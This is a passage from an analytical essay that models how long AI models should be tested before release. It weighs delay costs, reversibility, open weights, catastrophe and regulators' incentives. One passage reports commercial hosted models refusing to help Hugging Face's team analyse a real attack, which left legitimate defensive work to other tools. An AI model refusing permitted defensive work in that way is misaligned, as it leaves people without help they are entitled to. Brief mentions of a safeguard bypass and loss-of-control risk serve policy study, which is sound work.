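In the earlier example, a model has two serious problems and testers find 5% of the remaining ones each day. Suppose each finding avoids a loss of 100 units and each day of delay costs 1 unit. The first day of testing is worth about 2 × 0.05 × 100 = 10 units. The value of a day's testing falls to 1 unit after 46 days, when an average of 0.2 problems remain. After 30 days, another week would be worth about 13 units and cost 7, so the testers should continue. Another week after day 46 would be worth only about 6 units, which is less than it would cost.

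These inputs are invented, and the answer changes a lot with some of them:

| Change to the example | Best length of test | Problems left undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 days | 0.2 |
| Loss avoided per finding ($D$) halved | 32 days | 0.4 |
| Loss avoided per finding multiplied by ten | 92 days | 0.02 |
| Cost of delay ($c$) multiplied by ten | Immediate release | 2 |
| Number of problems ($a$) doubled | 60 days | 0.2 |
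| Testers' speed ($b$) doubled | 30 days | 0.1 |
| Testers' speed cut to 1% a day | 69 days | 1 |

The best length grows with the logarithm of $D$, so doubling $D$ adds 14 days whether it starts at 100 or at 10,000. If reviewers misjudge $D$ by a factor of two, they misjudge the best length by 14 days.

Testing should last longest when testers work at an intermediate speed. Fast testers can stop early because they have found nearly everything, and very slow testers should stop early because another day of their work reveals so little. The longest test in this example, about 74 days, is for testers who find 1.4% of the remaining problems a day. Bostrom (2026) found the same pattern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which models when to launch an AI far more capable than people. The longest waits came when progress in safety was neither very fast nor very slow.

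The rule assumes that the developer will release the model eventually. If testers find less than 0.5% of the remaining problems a day, the rule is to release immediately with both problems still there, at an expected loss of 200 units. But if the model is worth only 150 units in total to the people who would use it, the developer shouldn't release it. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) makes the same point about ordinary software. When delay is very costly, it is better to skip testing, but when fixing faults after release is very costly compared with the software's usefulness, it is better not to use the software.

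### Whether a release can be undone

Finding a problem early matters more when the harm would otherwise last longer. If a company runs the model on its own computers, it can cut off access, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Suppose a flaw lets attackers do 5 units of damage a day, and the developer notices and withdraws the model after 10 days. Finding the flaw before release would have avoided a loss of 50 units, which justifies a 32-day test if the other inputs stay the same. Withdrawing the model adds to the loss. Some organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access to it for two weeks, and others for longer.

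A developer can withdraw a model only after noticing that something is wrong, and attackers have good reason to keep a useful flaw secret. Good monitoring after release therefore reduces the testing needed before it. *Regulation with Experimentation*, by Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, analyses a general model in which somebody pays for experiments before introducing a new activity, keeps learning about it afterwards, and withdraws it if enough bad news accumulates.

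Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. The harm a release adds shrinks over time, because attackers would eventually have been able to download a comparable model from someone else.

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long that would take. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the gap in AISI's tests was six to ten months between January and September 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) gives an estimate near the top of AISI's newer range.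 On general benchmarks, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) found a gap of only about three months.

If a company published the weights of the best closed model, attackers might therefore have it about 200 days before they could download anything else as good at hacking. At 5 units of damage a day, they would do 1,000 units of damage in that time, and the best length for the test would be 92 days, almost three times as long as for the hosted model. This estimate probably overstates how many attackers could use the model. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run that model, so most criminals could not run it without renting or stealing computing power.

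A developer can also learn from public use of a model before publishing its weights, after which the developer can no longer withdraw it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later. In 2019 OpenAI waited 264 days between announcing GPT-2 and publishing its largest version. Eleven days is enough to notice an obvious failure, but probably not to find a flaw that attackers are careful to hide.

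American policy seems to do the opposite of what the rule suggests. The government's voluntary review reportedly exempts open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*; Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption does little harm while American open-weight models are less capable than others that anyone can download. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. The exemption would be much harder to defend if an American company published the weights of a model that was better at hacking than anything already available.

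### What a day of delay costs

The developer loses sales while it waits. Suppose a company sells $100 million of AI services a day and a new model would raise that by 10%. A 46-day review would cost it $460 million in sales. Society loses much less, because some customers will buy later and others will use a rival's model in the meantime. When a customer switches to a rival, the developer loses the whole sale, but the customer loses only the difference in quality and price.

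The closest estimate of the loss to users comes from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models a much more drastic delay. In it, an AI company puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. In the version with the smallest loss, the safety research lasts 7.5 months and customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is small partly because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so most of the five-year value comes later. Users should lose less per month during a pre-release review, because they keep the old model while they wait. Gan's figures come from a scenario based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from observed customers.

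Bostrom offers a far higher figure for a different kind of AI, one that could cure disease and ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might prevent most of those deaths. Reviewing an ordinary model for a month might delay these cures slightly, though not by a month. If each day of review delayed them by a thousandth of a day, it could lead to up to 170 more deaths. A 46-day test would then make sense only if each serious finding saved at least 17,000 lives.

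Delay also keeps the model from people who would use it for defence. Commey points out that a state agency or criminal group may be able to steal a restricted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign substitute, while a small hospital often can't. Withholding a model for long enough could therefore hold back defenders more than the most capable attackers.

This argument is much stronger against permanent restriction than against a short review. At Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers have an 11% chance of finding a substitute within 46 days, compared with 8% for defenders, so a delay of that length holds back nearly all of both groups. Within two years, the chances rise to 85% for attackers and 75% for defenders.

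Reviewers could reduce the harm from delay by letting selected defenders use the model during testing, but defenders need time to build protections with it. Commey assumes this takes about five months on average, in which case a 30-day head start gives a defender only about an 18% chance of having protection in place before attackers get the model or a substitute.

Open-weight models can be useful for defence as well. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but they refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers. A longer review of open-weight models would hurt defenders in cases like this, though Commey notes that one incident isn't enough to tell how often hosted models refuse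 such work.

A delay may also use up part of a lead over rivals. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. A 46-day halt in development would use up 19% to 38% of that lead, though a review that only postponed the sale would use up much less.

If free open-weight models catch up about three months after a closed model's release, a 46-day review could take away half of the developer's commercial lead, the time in which it has a better product to sell. The loss would be smaller if the open-weight developers train their models on the closed model's answers, because the review would delay them too.

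Nobody has put all of these costs together for AI. Commey lists six quantities that researchers would need to measure first, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work.

Economists have been better able to measure this trade-off for medical devices, because companies sell similar products in Europe and the United States under different testing rules. Grennan and Town used those differences to estimate how much doctors and patients learn from testing, and the losses from delaying products and making it more expensive to enter the market. They could not distinguish American policy from the best policy in their model, but they estimated that Europe would have gained from more testing. More monitoring after release could have brought further benefits. A similar study of AI would need countries with different review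 periods and reliable data on what happened after each release.

### Buying speed instead of days

More testers or computing power can replace some of the waiting. In the example, doubling the testers' speed shortens the best test from 46 days to 30 and halves the number of problems left undiscovered. The test's value minus the cost of delay rises from 134 units to 160. Society should therefore be willing to pay up to 26 units for the extra speed, which equals the cost of 26 days of delay.

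Computing power helps most with tests that can run in parallel. A hundred attempts at breaking into a simulated network take no longer than one if the testers have enough computing power to run them all at once. Extra staff or computing power does less to speed up the design of new tests.

Developers can make the same trade when they build safeguards. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a bypass, so extra effort doesn't guarantee that testers look in the right place.

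### Deciding as the results come in

The formula fixes the length of the test in advance, but reviewers learn as they test. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule that Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows published in 1988 for using this information in software testing. Testers estimate how many bugs remain from the number they have found so far, and stop when further testing would cost more than finding more bugs would save. Finding many bugs in the first weeks is a reason to expect more and keep testing.

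Dalal and Mallows had large programs with many bugs in mind. A review of an AI model may turn up only one or two serious problems, so reviewers also need a starting estimate. Suppose they expect two problems on average but are very unsure, giving a one-in-three chance that there are none and about a 9% chance that there are six or more. With the other inputs from the example, they should stop at these times:

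| Serious problems found so far | Stop after |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28 days |
| 1 | 40 days |
| 2 | 47 days |
| 3 | 53 days |

A model with no serious findings is released after four weeks, and each serious finding extends the review by one to two weeks. These times come from comparing the cost of one more day of testing with the benefit of that day alone. The best times are slightly longer, because reviewers who discovered something that day would also learn that further testing was worthwhile.

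*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models technologies that a company can expand but not shrink again. In the model, people learn about dangers both by using a technology more widely and by letting time pass. Expanding slowly delays the benefits but keeps open the choice to stop if bad news arrives. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open the option value of waiting, and it is highest before a developer publishes a model's weights.

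Waiting has this value only if someone learns something in the meantime. If a model sits in a queue for three weeks because the reviewers are busy, the delay has the same downsides as three weeks of testing, but the reviewers learn nothing about the model.

### Catastrophic losses

Some people would object that a possible catastrophe outweighs everything else. If even a few findings could prevent millions of deaths, weighing them against lost sales seems absurd.

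The formula can include such findings. Suppose one serious problem in 1,000 would lead to a disaster that does a million units of harm. That adds 1,000 units to the average value of a finding, and the best test length rises from 46 days to 94. If every finding prevented a disaster of that size, the best length would be 230 days. Even stakes this large therefore justify only months of extra testing, as long as testers can eventually find every problem.

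The tests probably can't detect every serious problem, and this is a stronger form of the objection. If they can't detect one serious problem in 100, an average of about 0.02 problems will remain however long the review lasts. If each problem causes a loss of a million units, the expected loss is 20,000 units. Someone who takes that figure seriously should restrict or cancel the release, because more days of the same tests won't reduce the expected loss.

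People also disagree about how much weight to give a catastrophe. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that delaying technological progress causes an extremely large loss because it prevents so many future lives. But he concluded that utilitarians should try to make progress safer rather than faster, because a disaster that ended humanity would prevent all of those lives.

Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today and reaches a very different result. If a successful launch of superintelligence raised their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching would increase their life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone was above about 97%. Under many of the paper's assumptions, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, leaving time for a final test. In the online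 version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and notes that the paper leaves out other important factors, including the interests of future generations.

Gan avoids putting a price on catastrophe. One policy in the scenario cuts the risk of losing control of AI from 75% to 8% and reduces the value customers receive over five years by 13%. Gan reports the two results separately and leaves readers to judge the trade-off. A government could also avoid pricing catastrophe by first setting a maximum acceptable risk, then using the stopping rule only for models below it.

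### Who bears the loss

A developer deciding how long to test will mainly count the losses it expects to pay for. If an attacker uses its model to shut down a hospital, most of the harm falls on the patients. Suppose the developer in the example bears 20% of the loss from each problem, through lawsuits, repairs and damage to its reputation. It would stop testing after 14 days, although 46 days would be best for society. If it also counted sales lost to rivals, making each day of delay cost it 2 units, it would release the model immediately.

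Commey also notes that a company that earns more by keeping a model exclusive may restrict it longer than society would want, and call this caution. The company's preferred release date is therefore a poor guide, because it may be too early or too late. Liability would help by making the developer pay for more of the harm, but a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. A guaranteed minimum test period doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

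Regulators don't bear the whole loss either. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the punishment is quick and certain. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. An agency with a strict deadline therefore has a reason to stop testing too early. Without a deadline, it may wait too long, because the public will blame it for an attack by a model it approved but will rarely notice the benefits it delayed.

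### Fixed numbers and case-by-case decisions

A rule that depends on estimates gives developers and reviewers a reason to distort them. A developer can exaggerate the losses from delay or how easily the model could be withdrawn. It can also steer reviewers towards parts of the model it has already tested, so that they find little and stop early. Reviewers who want more time can exaggerate the harm the model might cause.

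Political pressure can distort decisions even when no one is dishonest. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) models drug approval as a process in which a regulator repeatedly decides when to stop waiting, while learning about each product and facing outside pressure. Carpenter explains how larger firms can gain an advantage even if industry doesn't control the agency.

A fixed number of days is harder to manipulate, and it loses little value if it's roughly right. In the original example, the best test length is 46 days, which is worth 134 units after subtracting the cost of delay. A fixed 30 days is worth 125 units, and a fixed 60 days is worth 130.

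A single fixed length of testing works badly for very different models. For the open-weight model whose flaws would each do 1,000 units of harm, the net benefit of 30 days of testing is about 364 units lower than that of the best length, 92 days. For a model whose delay does 10 units of harm a day, a 30-day test does 145 units more harm than good.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that when a regulator doesn't know what a company knows or wants, it gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how fast the company may expand a technology and adjusting that limit as the regulator learns more. The limit depends only on the regulator's own information, so the company can't change it by making claims. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the limit later. In practice, however, AI reviewers get much of their information from the developer, which could still influence the limit by controlling what they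 see.

Officials could get many of the same benefits by setting different fixed testing periods for a few types of release, such as small updates, new hosted models and published weights, and listing in advance the findings that would extend each period. Developers would still argue about which type applied to their model, but it is much easier to check whether they plan to publish the weights than to estimate the cost of a day's delay.
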